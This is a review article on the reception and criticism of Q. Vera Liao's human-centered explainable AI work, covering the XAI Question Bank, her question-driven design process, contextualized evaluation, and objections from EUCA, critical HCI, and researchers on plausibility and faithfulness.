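# Reception and criticism of Q. Vera Liao's human-centered approach to explainable AI

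## What Liao proposed and who has used it

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the workings or outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It began decades ago with expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules. Current work concerns machine-learning models, especially neural networks, whose internal calculations are too large and complex for anyone to follow. Developers have two broad options. They can choose a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree, or they can keep the opaque model and use a separate method to explain it, which is called post-hoc explanation.

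LIME, a popular post-hoc method, explains one prediction at a time. It makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's weights serve as a list of the features that mattered. Because the formula only approximates the model, a sensible-looking list may leave out something the model relied on. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for how truthfully an explanation represents the way the model reached its output. Developers can test for faithfulness, but Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, acknowledged that the field still lacked principled ways to identify and communicate the limits of post-hoc explanations.

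Q. Vera Liao, a researcher in human-computer interaction, worked at IBM Research and then at Microsoft Research in Montreal. She is now an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science at the University of Michigan, according to the profile *Q. Vera Liao* from MIDAS, a data science institute there.

Liao's central argument starts from the idea, taken from the social sciences, that an explanation is an answer to a question. What people ask depends on what they already know and what they are trying to do. For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed a designer who worked on a supply-chain tool. A manager who learns that a shipment will be late wants to know why in order to decide what to do next. The manager can do nothing about the weather, but might be able to fix a smaller problem with a quick phone call. The same person's needs can also change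 over time. A doctor may want an overview of a risk-assessment system when first using it and later want the reasons for one patient's score, so grouping users by profession is too coarse.

Nobody can therefore rank explanation methods without saying who the explanation is for and what they need it for. Disclosing everything doesn't solve the problem, since a complete printout of a network's weights would help a doctor very little. Liao and Varshney add that purpose affects how much precision an explanation needs. Someone diagnosing a fault may need an exact causal chain, while someone who only wants to predict what the system will do next may need only a rough rule.

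There is some experimental support, at least in one setting, for the idea that the right explanation depends on its purpose. Liao and other researchers compared four kinds of explanation for a model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Liao and Varshney report that explanations of how a defendant would have to differ to get a low-risk prediction were better than explanations of the whole model at exposing unequal treatment of similar individuals. Liao's practical tools depend on a separate claim, that asking people for their questions is a reliable way to find the right explanation.

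### Building the Question Bank

The first of those tools is the XAI Question Bank, a list of questions users may ask about an AI system, grouped by type and linked to explanation methods. Liao and colleagues began with the methods rather than the users. They sorted post-hoc methods by the form of explanation a user would see (feature weights, rules, decision trees, examples) and matched each form to the questions it could help answer. Four question types came from earlier research on context-aware computing: how, why, why not and what if. The researchers drew two more from the existing methods, "how to be that" and "how to still be this". They also added questions about input, output and performance, for a total of nine categories.

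Here is one question of each type, put to a lender's credit model.

| Category | Example question | Typical way to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What past loans did the model learn from? | Documentation of the training data |
| Output | What should a loan officer do with the score? | Documentation of the system's scope and use |
| Performance | When is the model likely to be wrong? | Accuracy figures, or the uncertainty of each prediction |
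| How | What does the model weigh most overall? | Feature weights, rules or a tree for the whole model |
| Why | Why did this applicant get a bad rating? | Feature weights for this applicant, or similar past cases |
| Why not | Why did this applicant not get a good rating? | Features that separate the two outcomes |
| How to be that | What would have to change for a good rating? | A small change that alters the prediction |
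| How to still be this | How far could income fall before a good rating is lost? | Ranges or rules that keep the prediction the same |
| What if | What if the applicant asked for half the sum? | The prediction for the altered input |

The researchers then interviewed 20 design and user-experience practitioners at IBM, nearly all of whom worked on different products. Each practitioner first listed the questions users of a product would ask, then went through the categories on cards. The interviews yielded 170 user questions, 124 of which fit the nine categories. Liao and colleagues discarded 22 of the other 46 because they did not generalize to AI products, such as a request for the summary of an article. They grouped the remaining 24 into five new forms of question under an extra heading, "Others". These include how the system will change over time, what a technical term means, and what results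 other people have had with the system.

The figure of 124 out of 170 questions, or 73%, may slightly overstate how well the list fits, because the researchers counted questions from the whole interview, including the part where practitioners had the cards in front of them. A larger limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that designers were speaking for users. All the designers also worked for one company, mostly on tools for analysis and decision support.

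"Why" and "why not" questions came up for every product, and practitioners often ranked them at the top. To the researchers' surprise, practitioners repeatedly ranked performance at the bottom. Only three of the user questions concerned counterfactual cases, which include "what if", "how to be that" and "how to still be this". The Question Bank included those categories almost entirely because methods existed to answer them, rather than because designers had heard users ask. Liao and colleagues thought demand might grow once people knew such explanations were possible.

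### One refusal, two questions

A refused loan shows why the categories need different methods. Suppose a lender rejects an applicant because a model predicts default, and the applicant asks why. Either LIME or SHAP can be used to answer. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to assign each feature a share of the prediction. The answer might be that a short credit history counted most against the application, followed by existing debt.

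The applicant then asks what would have to change, a case that Ma (2024) also uses in the survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. The list of weights does not show how much debt the applicant would have to repay, or whether repaying it would be enough. A counterfactual method searches for a small change to the inputs that alters the prediction, such as $3,000 less debt with everything else the same. The applicant can act on that result, but it does not show which feature weighed most in the refusal.

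But picking the right type of method does not guarantee a usable answer. *From Black Boxes to Conversations* (Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2022) includes a sample exchange about a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The user, aged 39, asks why the model did not predict the higher income. The program replies that it would have if the user were at least 66.3 years old and in a different class of employment. The user objects that this is hard and asks about changing only occupation.

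### From questions to a design

The Question Bank by itself does not tell a product team what to do on Monday morning. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) addressed that in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, which sets out four steps:

1. Designers ask users what they would want to know about the system, why they would ask, and what a good answer would look like.
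2. Designers group the questions, decide which categories matter most, and draw a list of user requirements from the reasons people gave.
3. Designers and AI engineers match the chosen categories to explanation methods, with the help of a guide based on the Question Bank.
4. The team builds a design, checks it against the requirements and revises it, preferably with users giving feedback.

Users therefore take part at the beginning and, ideally, again at the end. The main trial involved a system to predict patients' risk of events such as unplanned hospitalization. Nine doctors and research nurses, four of them recruited from within the technology company building the system, produced 54 questions. All nine asked why a patient was at risk, and six asked how to reduce the risk, a "how to be that" question. The 2020 interviews had produced only three such counterfactual questions. The difference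 fits Liao's view that needs depend on the situation, because a clinician looking at a high-risk patient has an obvious reason to ask how to reduce the risk.

The team chose feature weights to answer the "why" questions and a contrastive method to answer the "how to be that" questions. The contrastive method lists the features that would lower the predicted risk if they changed. The first version was of little use because it suggested eliminating things like past emergency visits, which clinicians cannot change. The team noticed this when it checked the design against its own requirements, one of which was to help clinicians find the most actionable next step. Engineers then barred the method from suggesting unchangeable features, and designers linked the remaining ones to practical actions, such as a vaccine order for pneumonia risk. The same clinicians later gave feedback on the design.

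This example illustrates well what the requirements add, since the category alone had led to the unhelpful list. It is much weaker evidence that the process works, because Liao and colleagues withheld the final system and the last round of user research as proprietary and published no measurement of whether clinicians understood more or made better decisions.

Participants in the trial produced between 3 and 12 questions each, and their experience with AI affected both the number and the breadth. The participant who produced 12 had worked extensively with AI systems. For teams with little access to users, Liao and colleagues suggest going through the Question Bank as a checklist and, if necessary, having the team itself judge which questions apply. They allow a similar shortcut in the fourth step. A team that took both shortcuts could complete the user-centered process without hearing from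 any users, although the researchers clearly mean these as fallbacks.

Two later proposals extend the same argument. Contextualized evaluation (2022) would weigh the criteria for a good explanation differently depending on the usage context, meaning what someone wants the explanation for. The LLM transparency roadmap (2023), which Liao wrote with Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, is a research agenda for making large language models understandable to the different people they affect.

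### Citation and use

Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) found that the Question Bank had been cited far more often than it had been applied. In *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, they reported 434 citations of the 2020 paper on Google Scholar in May 2023, and 214 in the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery. Many of the citing papers mentioned it only in a literature review or to support a theoretical point. A few built something on it, and only a few used it to investigate what users need. One of these studies surveyed 20 users of a bird-identification app. Sipos and colleagues did not review the citing papers systematically, but said that someone should.

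Those citation totals are more than three years old, but even newer totals would be weak evidence of use. Liao's work has also influenced how others frame the subject, even when they don't apply her tools. Ma, for instance, acknowledges drawing heavily on it in writing the survey, but the survey does not test those tools.

Liao and colleagues described two industry projects, the hospital system and a crime-analytics product whose team had completed only the first half of the process. Both projects were part of developing the process, so neither counts as independent adoption. Later uses come mainly from academic research. The most sustained is in conversational systems, where a user types questions about a model and a program replies with explanations.

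In 2022, Nguyen and colleagues tried to build software that could answer every question in the list. They counted 73 questions, whereas Sipos and colleagues worked with 49. Much of the difference seems to come from numbering variants separately. For example, a single entry on how the system will adapt, change, drift or improve accounts for eleven of the 73. The researchers used the language model GPT-3 to paraphrase the questions and had seven people with machine-learning backgrounds rate how well the paraphrases kept the original meaning. They then trained a classifier to match a user's wording to a question in the list, and the matched question determined the explanation method.

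For some questions on the list, including the one about the system's overall logic, the researchers found no method that met their selection criteria. Many others did not need an explanation algorithm because the answers were in documentation of the model or its data. In a follow-up, Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) conceded that their fixed reply templates gave users a poor experience and that the program could not answer questions requiring outside knowledge.

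The same three researchers and two new collaborators later presented an assistant in *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It uses a language model to choose among 11 functions based on the Question Bank. One function retrieves a prediction and the other ten handle explanatory questions. In a study with 30 participants, the researchers took TalkToModel, an older explanation assistant, and replaced only the part that manages the conversation. People completed tasks more accurately and in fewer turns with the modified version. This is a measured benefit from a system that uses the Question Bank, but the study compared two ways of running a conversation over the same underlying explanations, so it cannot show that Liao's categories are better than another set.

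Like *SimXAI*, the study *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) drew on the Question Bank. It used the bank as its main framework for choosing what users could ask, and added questions from other collections.

In medicine, He, Hong and colleagues compiled a library of what users need from medical XAI. According to Sipos and colleagues, the library adapts the Question Bank to medicine, based on a literature review. He, Hong and colleagues used the library to design a prototype that explains electrocardiogram diagnoses to consumers rather than physicians, and then evaluated the prototype with users. Theirs is one of the few projects that have used the Question Bank to design a system and then tested it.

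In *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025) worry that doctors accept computer recommendations too readily, and that explanations can make this worse. Liao goes from a user's question to a method that answers it, but they reverse this and turn the method's output into a question for the doctor. If feature weights show that a symptom drove a recommendation, the system might ask the doctor whether that symptom is really relevant in this patient's case. They combined the Question Bank with a scheme of Socratic questions from education to get ten types of question, on topics such as alternatives to the recommendation and the patient's preferences. They describe Liao's work as useful but still centered on algorithms and data. Two medical and three educational researchers gave favorable feedback on the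 taxonomy, but its effect on actual decisions is untested.

*Explainable AI Design Cards* (Bryan-Kinns, 2026), a design toolkit with roots in the arts, also draws on the Question Bank. It lists the 2020 paper as one of its three sources, alongside a manifesto on explainable AI for the arts. A British arts and humanities research council funded the program behind the cards. Designers using the cards first find out what users need AI for, then decide which explanations those users need, and then make choices about the interface. This order is close to that of Liao's own process. The cards make her questions available to people who don't read conference papers on XAI, but their publication is not evidence that design teams use them.

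## Whether a list of questions captures what people need

Sipos and colleagues tested the Question Bank most directly, by watching people use an AI system instead of asking designers what users had said. In March and April 2022, they had 12 art historians try imgs.ai, a tool that searches museum collections for images that look alike. Users can choose which numerical description of the images the tool compares and how it measures similarity. Each participant spent about 25 minutes on a search related to their own research, thinking aloud as they went. The researchers did not prompt them to say what needed explaining, so their questions came from the task.

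Three researchers then compared the transcripts with the 49 questions in the bank. They worked separately, met after each of four rounds and debated every assignment until they agreed. When a participant needed to know something the bank did not cover, the researchers drafted a new question and kept it only if they judged that it would matter for other AI systems too. They added 11 questions and a new category for the user interface.

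| Category | Questions added, in plain words |
|---|---|
| User interface (new) | What can I do with this system? What does this button do? |
| How | How does a setting I can change affect the results? |
| What if | What would the results be with a different setting? |
| Output | Where does this image come from? What range of images can appear? How many can the system show? Why did it show these before I had done anything? |
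| Others | How have updates changed the system? Does it learn from what I do? Who is responsible for it? |

Sipos and colleagues still found the bank useful, but concluded that it has too little on practical use. Whether that is a fault depends on how much counts as explanation. Explaining what a button does hardly seems a job for XAI, since a help page could cover it. But in 2020 Liao and colleagues defined explainability broadly, to include information about a system's data and performance. That definition makes it hard to exclude questions about which museum an image came from or who is responsible for the tool.

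The coders also had trouble with questions already on the list. They had written a working definition for each one, yet they often matched the same statement to both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" That overlap would do little harm in a design project, because both questions belong to the "how" category and lead to the same methods. Vague words are a bigger problem. "Data" could mean the images that trained the model or the images a user can find with it, and the team had to decide that the list's question about the source of the data meant only the training images. A designer who missed the difference might answer an art historian's question about a painting by describing the training set.

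All the participants were art historians using one tool, and the researchers had not yet checked whether outsiders understood the new questions. The two questions about settings arose because imgs.ai lets users change settings, which many AI products don't. A single short session probably also favors the questions people ask when they first use a system. The designers Liao interviewed said that questions about input and output come up mostly at that stage. Although Sipos and colleagues call several needs frequent or repeated, their paper gives no counts, so readers can't tell how much of what the art historians wanted to know was missing from the bank.

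A 2023 survey of 20 users of a bird-identification app, by Kim and colleagues, points to the same conclusion, at least as Sipos and colleagues summarize it. Its questions followed the bank's nine categories, plus one on transparency. All kinds of users wanted practical information that would help them work with the app, while those who wanted details of the AI were mostly technical professionals. Because the questions came from the bank, the survey is better evidence of which categories matter to whom than of what the bank leaves out.

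### The objections from EUCA

Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA* (End-User-Centered Explainable AI), criticize the 2020 paper directly and offer an alternative framework. It is built around 12 forms of explanation that people can understand without technical training, such as similar examples, decision rules and lists of influential features. They put the forms on cards for four tasks, in health, safety, finance and education, and had 32 lay participants choose and sort the cards to help design the explanations they wanted.

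Their most damaging point, which is correct, is that Liao and colleagues gave no evidence that the methods matched to a question answer it. Four other XAI experts reviewed the table that matches questions to methods, but no users tried the resulting explanations, and the team itself called the table "perhaps over-simplified". Liao and colleagues' interviews also contain a counterexample. One practitioner found LIME unsatisfying because it might attribute a prediction that an item of clothing would not sell to its boot cut, without showing whether a skinny cut would do better.

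Two of the EUCA researchers later ran into a more serious case. In *Making Power Explicable in AI*, Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh (2025) describe showing neurosurgeons the output of an AI system that grades brain tumors from MRI scans. Color marked the parts of the scan that mattered most to the prediction, a form of answer the Question Bank lists for "why" questions. One neurosurgeon compared it to asking which part of a car makes it move and getting a picture of the dashboard, with a little red on the accelerator and some on various buttons. The three researchers are criticizing this form of explanation in general, not Liao's table, but the table has the same problem because an explanation can be of the right type for a question and still tell the person who asked almost nothing.

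EUCA's study comes closer to a test because its participants saw the forms of explanation they were judging. However, the cards were only rough mock-ups, so the study could show which forms people chose and why, but not whether explanations from a working system would answer people's questions.

Jin and colleagues also object that Liao's framework gives users no chance to comment on a design before a team builds it. The 2020 paper does suggest sorting question cards with users. But in its brief sketch of a design process, the team chooses a method based on the users' main question and then adjusts the output without asking users again. Liao and colleagues largely addressed this in the last step of their 2021 process, though user feedback there is preferred, not required. The objection now applies mainly to teams that skip that feedback.

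Liao's framework is one of three criticized for relying on a fixed list. If designers can choose only from questions written in advance, they miss needs outside the list and technical solutions that nobody has linked to a question. But Liao and colleagues did not claim that their question bank was complete. They called it "just a starting point" and invited practitioners to revise it. Their 2021 process also begins with users' own questions, which the team then sorts into categories.

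The objection still partly applies at the sorting stage. An art historian can ask who is responsible for a system, but the table gives the team no explanation method for that question. EUCA has a similar weakness, because its participants chose from 12 forms of explanation that researchers had already selected.

The two groups of critics disagree about what kind of tool the Question Bank is. Sipos and colleagues think it needs to look beyond the technical workings of AI, while Jin and colleagues class it with frameworks that start from user requirements alone. Jin and colleagues consider that approach risky for AI because users and designers may settle on something that no available model or data can deliver. They cite a clinical decision-support project where this happened.

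The question bank was derived from existing methods, which supports Sipos and colleagues' view and is close to what EUCA recommends. Jin and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they criticize earlier frameworks for confining users to predefined questions.

In the 2020 interviews, practitioners had already reported that users' most frequent questions about output concerned how to make the best use of it. A designer of a clinical tool said that doctors disliked explanations that amounted to "this is how I do it, take it or leave it". The designer said doctors already knew how to choose a treatment and needed help with everything around that decision. The finding from the art historians therefore extends something Liao and colleagues had reported, and neither group of critics rejects her aim of fitting explanations to users.

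### The case from critical HCI

Critical HCI is human-computer interaction research that examines the assumptions, power relations and exclusions built into technology and its design methods. It raises doubts that would remain even if the list of questions were longer. The works below mostly discuss XAI in general and do not directly attack the Question Bank. Some cite Liao with approval, but their arguments can be combined into a case against any catalogue of user questions.

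A catalogue of questions assumes an individual user who already has certain needs, which a designer can discover by asking. Feminist theorists of science argue instead that knowledge depends on people's social and historical position. In *Emergent, not Immanent*, Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026) review the small body of feminist work on XAI, including Hancox-Li and Kumar's call for XAI to allow several interpretations of a model and to let marginalized people take part in explanations. Morreale and colleagues add that explaining changes the person involved. A musician who explores a model's output with explanation tools may end up with different expertise, and presumably with different questions.

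Liao's 2020 paper accounts for differences among users by naming five factors that affect what they ask, including their stage of using the system and the kind of decision they face. But Liao's expectation that demand for counterfactual explanations would grow with awareness supports much of the critics' case. If people's questions depend on what they have learned to ask for, a record of their present questions is an incomplete guide to their needs.

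A deeper disagreement concerns where the meaning of an explanation comes from. Morreale and colleagues argue that much of XAI treats meaning as already inside the model, where the right method can bring it out. They draw on the theorist Karen Barad, who starts from quantum experiments in which what physicists observe depends on the apparatus they use. On this view, the model, the method, the person and the setting produce an explanation together. A colored patch on a photograph, for example, explains nothing until somebody reads it as a sign that the model has learned to associate those pixels with cats.

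Different methods and people can therefore explain the same output differently, and Morreale and colleagues want interfaces to show these disagreements. In one of their imagined examples, a musician uses three tools for explaining a music generator. One labels a string passage as melody, another as accompaniment and the third as background texture, and the musician sees all three labels instead of an average. Morreale and colleagues have not tested such an interface with users. In *Matters of Explanation*, Klumbytė and Draude also treat understanding as something that emerges in a process, and they suggest using physical objects and bodily interaction to support it.

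Morreale and colleagues do not cite the Question Bank, and their argument fits only part of it. From the start, Liao's approach involves the person asking the question. They say that asking why the model gave one output rather than another makes the person part of the explanation, and the bank has a category for these "why not" questions. Their criticism applies better to the later step, where designers look up a method and treat its output as the answer.

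Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, give a more concrete reason to be careful with that step. They compare four techniques that map the important parts of an image, and argue that each relies on a different idea of what an explanation is. The simplest assumes that the explanation exists in the model's own calculations. Another, Integrated Gradients, can explain an image only by comparing it with a reference point, so anyone reading its map needs to know what that reference point was.

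Liao's table groups such maps together as answers to "why". Mattioli and colleagues' argument concerns XAI methods in general, but it implies that designers who use her table need to know more about a method than the form of its output.

The part of the case with the clearest practical consequences concerns people who are affected by a system but never use it. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, call them "subjects" and give patients and customers as examples. They imagine a hospital model that predicts whether people with chronic heart failure will be readmitted within 30 days. They warn that explaining the prediction to the clinician, the obvious audience, risks leaving out the patient, who is most directly affected. The clinician might get a chart of the features that contributed most to the prediction, and this chart could present earlier hospital stays as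 a neutral medical fact even if they partly reflect a patient's poverty.

Dhar and colleagues cite the 2020 paper in support of their approach, but their imagined case closely resembles Liao's own hospital project, in which only clinicians supplied the questions. The 2020 interviews were also limited geographically, since all but two of the 20 practitioners worked in the United States. Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh treat such choices as a matter of power, and recommend that developers ask "for whom?" and "who can be put at risk?" in design decisions large and small.

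A list of questions does not have to leave these people out. It includes "why" and "how to be that," which a refused loan applicant wants to know. People are excluded when a team decides whom to interview, and a hospital team could interview patients too. But none of the list's nine categories covers how to challenge a decision, and the list did not ask who is responsible until Sipos and colleagues added that question.

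### Liao's work with Ehsan

Liao had already looked beyond the single user in work with Upol Ehsan, another researcher in human-centered XAI, and others. This work predates the papers by Dhar and Morreale but addresses several of the same concerns. In 2021 the group proposed "social transparency", which means showing users how other people have worked with an AI system, such as who accepted or rejected its advice and why. Morreale and colleagues cite the proposal in support of their own view because it treats explanation as something people work out together within their social practices. Liao, in this later work, and these critics largely agree about where meaning comes from.

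Ehsan, Liao and colleagues also compared how people with and without a background in AI perceive explanations. Both groups trusted numbers too much, though for different reasons. The result supports the critics' point that people's backgrounds shape what they take from an explanation. It also raises a problem for the Question Bank, since the explanation people ask for may not be the one that serves them best.

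Another project borrowed the idea of "seamful" design, which reveals a system's gaps and mismatches instead of hiding them. The researchers asked practitioners and users to look for ways an AI system's assumptions would not fit the setting where people used it, and to consider which mismatches to reveal. This is close to what Morreale and colleagues want from an interface.

The work with Ehsan does less for people who are affected by a system but never use it. Social transparency helps users learn from one another, and the study of AI backgrounds compared people viewing explanations. A patient who never uses the system gains little from either. Seamful design could include patients, but only if a team invites them.

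The Question Bank has also changed little as a result. Liao's team updated it in September 2021, after proposing social transparency, but Sipos and colleagues had to add a question about who is responsible for the system. A team that uses only the list will get very little of what Liao and Ehsan have since added.

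## Whether an explanation may give up accuracy to suit its user

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) set out contextualized evaluation, which is based on Liao's view that an explanation's purpose affects how exact it has to be. They thought researchers tested explanations in ways that ignored what people would use them for. Some researchers only computed scores for faithfulness and stability. Others asked people which of two explanations was "better" without saying for what purpose. Watching real users at work would be more informative, but it is expensive, so Liao and colleagues wanted to know which cheaper tests matter most for a given purpose.

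They drew 12 criteria for a good explanation from earlier research, along with six usage contexts: improving a model, assessing its capabilities, making a decision with its help, adjusting its behavior, learning about its subject area, and auditing it. They then asked people to rate the importance of each criterion in each context on a five-point scale. The table shows the average ratings for the two contexts that differ most on faithfulness.

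| Criterion | A good explanation... | Auditing | Capability assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | is true to how the AI reached its output | 4.66 | 4.10 |
| Translucence | makes its own limits clear | 4.36 | 4.24 |
| Completeness | covers everything the AI used, or applies to many outputs | 4.28 | 3.45 |
| Uncertainty | shows how confident the AI is | 4.06 | 4.24 |
| Stability | stays consistent for similar cases | 3.97 | 4.06 |
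| Interactivity | can answer follow-up questions | 3.93 | 3.78 |
| Comprehensibility | is easy to understand | 3.60 | 4.24 |
| Actionability | helps the person decide what to do next | 3.34 | 3.78 |
| Coherence | fits what the person already knows | 3.27 | 3.69 |
| Personalization | suits the person's needs and preferences | 2.87 | 3.94 |
| Compactness | gives only what is necessary | 2.84 | 3.58 |
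| Novelty | offers something new or surprising | 2.73 | 2.74 |

The ratings combine two surveys. In the first, 35 XAI experts each imagined one of five applications, such as hiring or medical diagnosis. In the second, 32 crowd workers who owned financial assets imagined an investment app, after learning the definitions through examples from a movie recommender. The crowd workers skipped model improvement because few had any experience of it. Among the experts, the choice of application did not significantly affect the ratings, but the usage context did, as Liao's approach would predict. The two groups disagreed on some points, including personalization. Experts rated it near the bottom overall, while the crowd workers gave it 4.28 for capability assessment, tied with comprehensibility at the top of their list.

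Faithfulness ranked first overall, and by a clear margin for auditing. For capability assessment, comprehensibility ranked higher. Liao and colleagues concluded that faithfulness is critical but that people will compromise on it in some contexts, so whether a post-hoc explanation is acceptable depends on its use.

The ratings don't fully support that conclusion. For capability assessment, comprehensibility and faithfulness were only 0.14 points apart, and the researchers' analysis put both in the top group of criteria. Faithfulness averaged 4.10 out of 5, which hardly suggests that respondents were indifferent to it. The surveys also asked how important each criterion was, not how much faithfulness someone would give up for an explanation that was easier to read.

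The written comments come closer to that second question. One participant thought that "some omission on details may be beneficial for first-comers". But leaving details out is different from getting them wrong. The list of criteria separates completeness from faithfulness, and a newcomer who is happy with three reasons out of twenty would not necessarily accept false ones.

Liao and colleagues urge caution about the numbers. Their samples were small, and people's opinions about imagined situations may not match how they behave when given a real explanation.

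### Adding up the scores

Liao and colleagues suggest scoring an XAI technique on every criterion, using the ratings to help choose weights, and adding up the weighted scores for each context. A low total would be a warning against using the technique in that context. For example, they expect that explanations based on similar past cases would do well for decision support and badly for auditing.

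They give no worked figures, so the scores below are invented and, for simplicity, cover only two criteria. Explanation A is accurate but hard to follow, while Explanation B is clear but much less accurate. The weights are the ratings from the table, so A's total for an audit is 0.9 × 4.66 + 0.4 × 3.60 = 5.63.

| | Faithfulness | Comprehensibility | Total for auditing | Total for capability assessment |
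|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 5.63 | 5.39 |
| Explanation B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 5.57 | 5.87 |

B wins for capability assessment, as Liao's argument would lead one to expect, but it also nearly wins for the audit. If its comprehensibility rose from 0.90 to 0.92, B would win there too, and an auditor checking for illegal discrimination would get an explanation that is only half faithful. A sum lets clarity make up for inaccuracy in every context, and the ratings are too close together to prevent this. If the sum included all 12 criteria, faithfulness would carry less than 11% of the total weight for an audit, although people rated it the most important. Liao and colleagues say only that the ratings can inform the weights, so a team could exaggerate the differences between the ratings, but the surveys don't show by how much.

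A minimum faithfulness score would be a better repair. A minimum of 0.7 for audits would exclude B before any scores were added up, while a minimum of 0.5 for capability assessment would keep it. This preserves Liao's main idea, since the minimum can vary with the context. But it would need a new kind of survey, because a rating of importance does not show the lowest score someone would accept.

*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) also makes some criteria prerequisites for others instead of simply adding up scores. Under this framework, an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible, and intelligible to be useful. Prerequisites stop a high score on one criterion from excusing a failure on another, but only if the failed criterion is a required one. The most determined technical critics oppose making plausibility a requirement.

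### Why users' approval proves little

Users can't see a model's calculations, so they can judge an explanation only by whether it seems reasonable to them. They will accept a false explanation that fits their expectations and may reject a true one that exposes something strange about the model. If so, users' approval, however widespread, is no evidence that an explanation is correct.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the example of a separate text generator that could be trained on explanations people wrote and then used to comment on a model's decisions. Its output will sound like a good human explanation because it learned to imitate them, but it need not reflect how the model decided. They consider it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness and complain that many researchers do not say which they are measuring.

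The confusion matters because plausibility is widely used. Jin, who also worked on EUCA, and two colleagues make the fullest case against it in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023). They cite a review of 181 papers that tested new XAI methods quantitatively, in which plausibility was the most common criterion, used in 68 papers. A typical test measures how much the image region a method highlights overlaps with the region a human expert marked.

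Jin, Li and Hamarneh point out that the expert's marks are the wrong standard, because the marks show how a person would decide, while the explanation is supposed to show how the model decided. Choosing the most plausible explanation method for a given model also doesn't make the model more accurate. It makes explanations more convincing for wrong predictions as well as right ones. They call a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction a "misleading explanation".

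They also prove that if an explanation's plausibility is unrelated to whether the model is right, plausible explanations cannot make a person and a model together more accurate than the better of the two. Suppose a model is right in 80 cases out of 100 and a doctor working alone is right in 70. If the doctor accepts the model's answer 60% of the time, but is no more likely to accept it when it is right, the pair will get 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 70 = 76 cases right. Changing how often the doctor accepts the model's answer only moves the result between 70 and 80.

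To beat 80, the doctor has to accept right answers more often than wrong ones. If the doctor accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, and gets 70% of the 22 rejected cases right alone, the total rises to about 87. The explanations would have to be less convincing when the model is wrong. Earlier work by the same group on two medical imaging tasks suggests that they often aren't, since it found no statistical difference in plausibility between explanations of correct and incorrect predictions. In a separate test on brain tumor scans, plausibility had only a low to moderate correlation with the quality of the model's decision.

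Jin, Li and Hamarneh criticize a common practice in XAI, not contextualized evaluation, and their criticism does not apply to much of Liao's proposal. Coherence, the criterion closest to plausibility, ranked tenth of the 12 in the combined ratings. Comprehensibility differs from plausibility because an explanation can be easy to understand and still surprising. Jin, Li and Hamarneh make the same distinction using an image classifier that identifies a bee by the flower beneath it. A heatmap with a caption can make this bad reason clear. Liao and colleagues also recommend measuring comprehensibility partly by whether people understood the explanation correctly, so the measure does not have to depend on whether they liked it.

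The objection is stronger against the idea that users can choose to give up some faithfulness. Users can see how short an explanation is but not how false it is, so they don't know what they are giving up. Liao's best answer is translucence, which means disclosing where an explanation stops being reliable so that users can make the trade knowingly. Translucence came second overall in the combined ratings, but Liao and colleagues say that current XAI research does little to support it.

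Others have gone further than Liao in accepting explanations that give up accuracy to suit the user. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) suggests that users may benefit more from explanations that are plausible in context than from exhaustive algorithmic detail. It reports that users never asked to understand the mechanics, but this is weak evidence that they can safely do without that understanding. After raising experts' concerns, the paper accepts that an explanation can be meaningful to a user without being faithful or true. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, still lists plausibility among the properties an explanation should have.

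### When a faithful explanation misleads

Measuring faithfulness directly is an alternative to relying on approval, but Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that the usual methods can't establish correctness either.

One of their examples involves a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a good model corrects each patient's reading for age. LIME or SHAP may therefore give age a large weight, even though age alone does not predict who has the disease. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

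An explanation that lists age is faithful, because the model does use age. But a doctor who knows that age is irrelevant to the disease may reject a sound model, while another may conclude that age is a risk factor. The standard test of faithfulness misses this problem because it checks only whether the model's predictions get worse when a feature the explanation lists as important is removed, and removing age does make them worse. Haufe and colleagues show that even a simple linear model can have this problem, so choosing a readable model instead of a post-hoc explanation would not avoid it.

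Like Liao, Haufe and colleagues would start by finding out what users and other stakeholders need to know. A regulator may ask whether race unduly affects hiring decisions, a physician whether a model relies on features with no biological relevance, and a developer which features can be dropped. No single explanation answers all three questions. Haufe and colleagues would therefore write a formal definition of a correct answer for each question, design methods to meet it, and test them on artificial data where the right answer is known. Only then would they improve secondary qualities such as agreement with human knowledge. Liao lets the importance of faithfulness vary with the context, whereas Haufe and colleagues let the definition of correctness vary but always put correctness first.

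For audits, Haufe and colleagues have the stronger position, and their argument also weakens the case for a minimum faithfulness score. Different faithfulness metrics often rank different methods first, so a developer could choose one that a favorite method passes. A minimum score would need a metric suited to the auditor's question. Formal definitions also have a weakness, as Haufe and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody can prove formally that a definition captures what the stakeholder meant. Someone has to go back and ask the stakeholder, and Liao's methods address that step.

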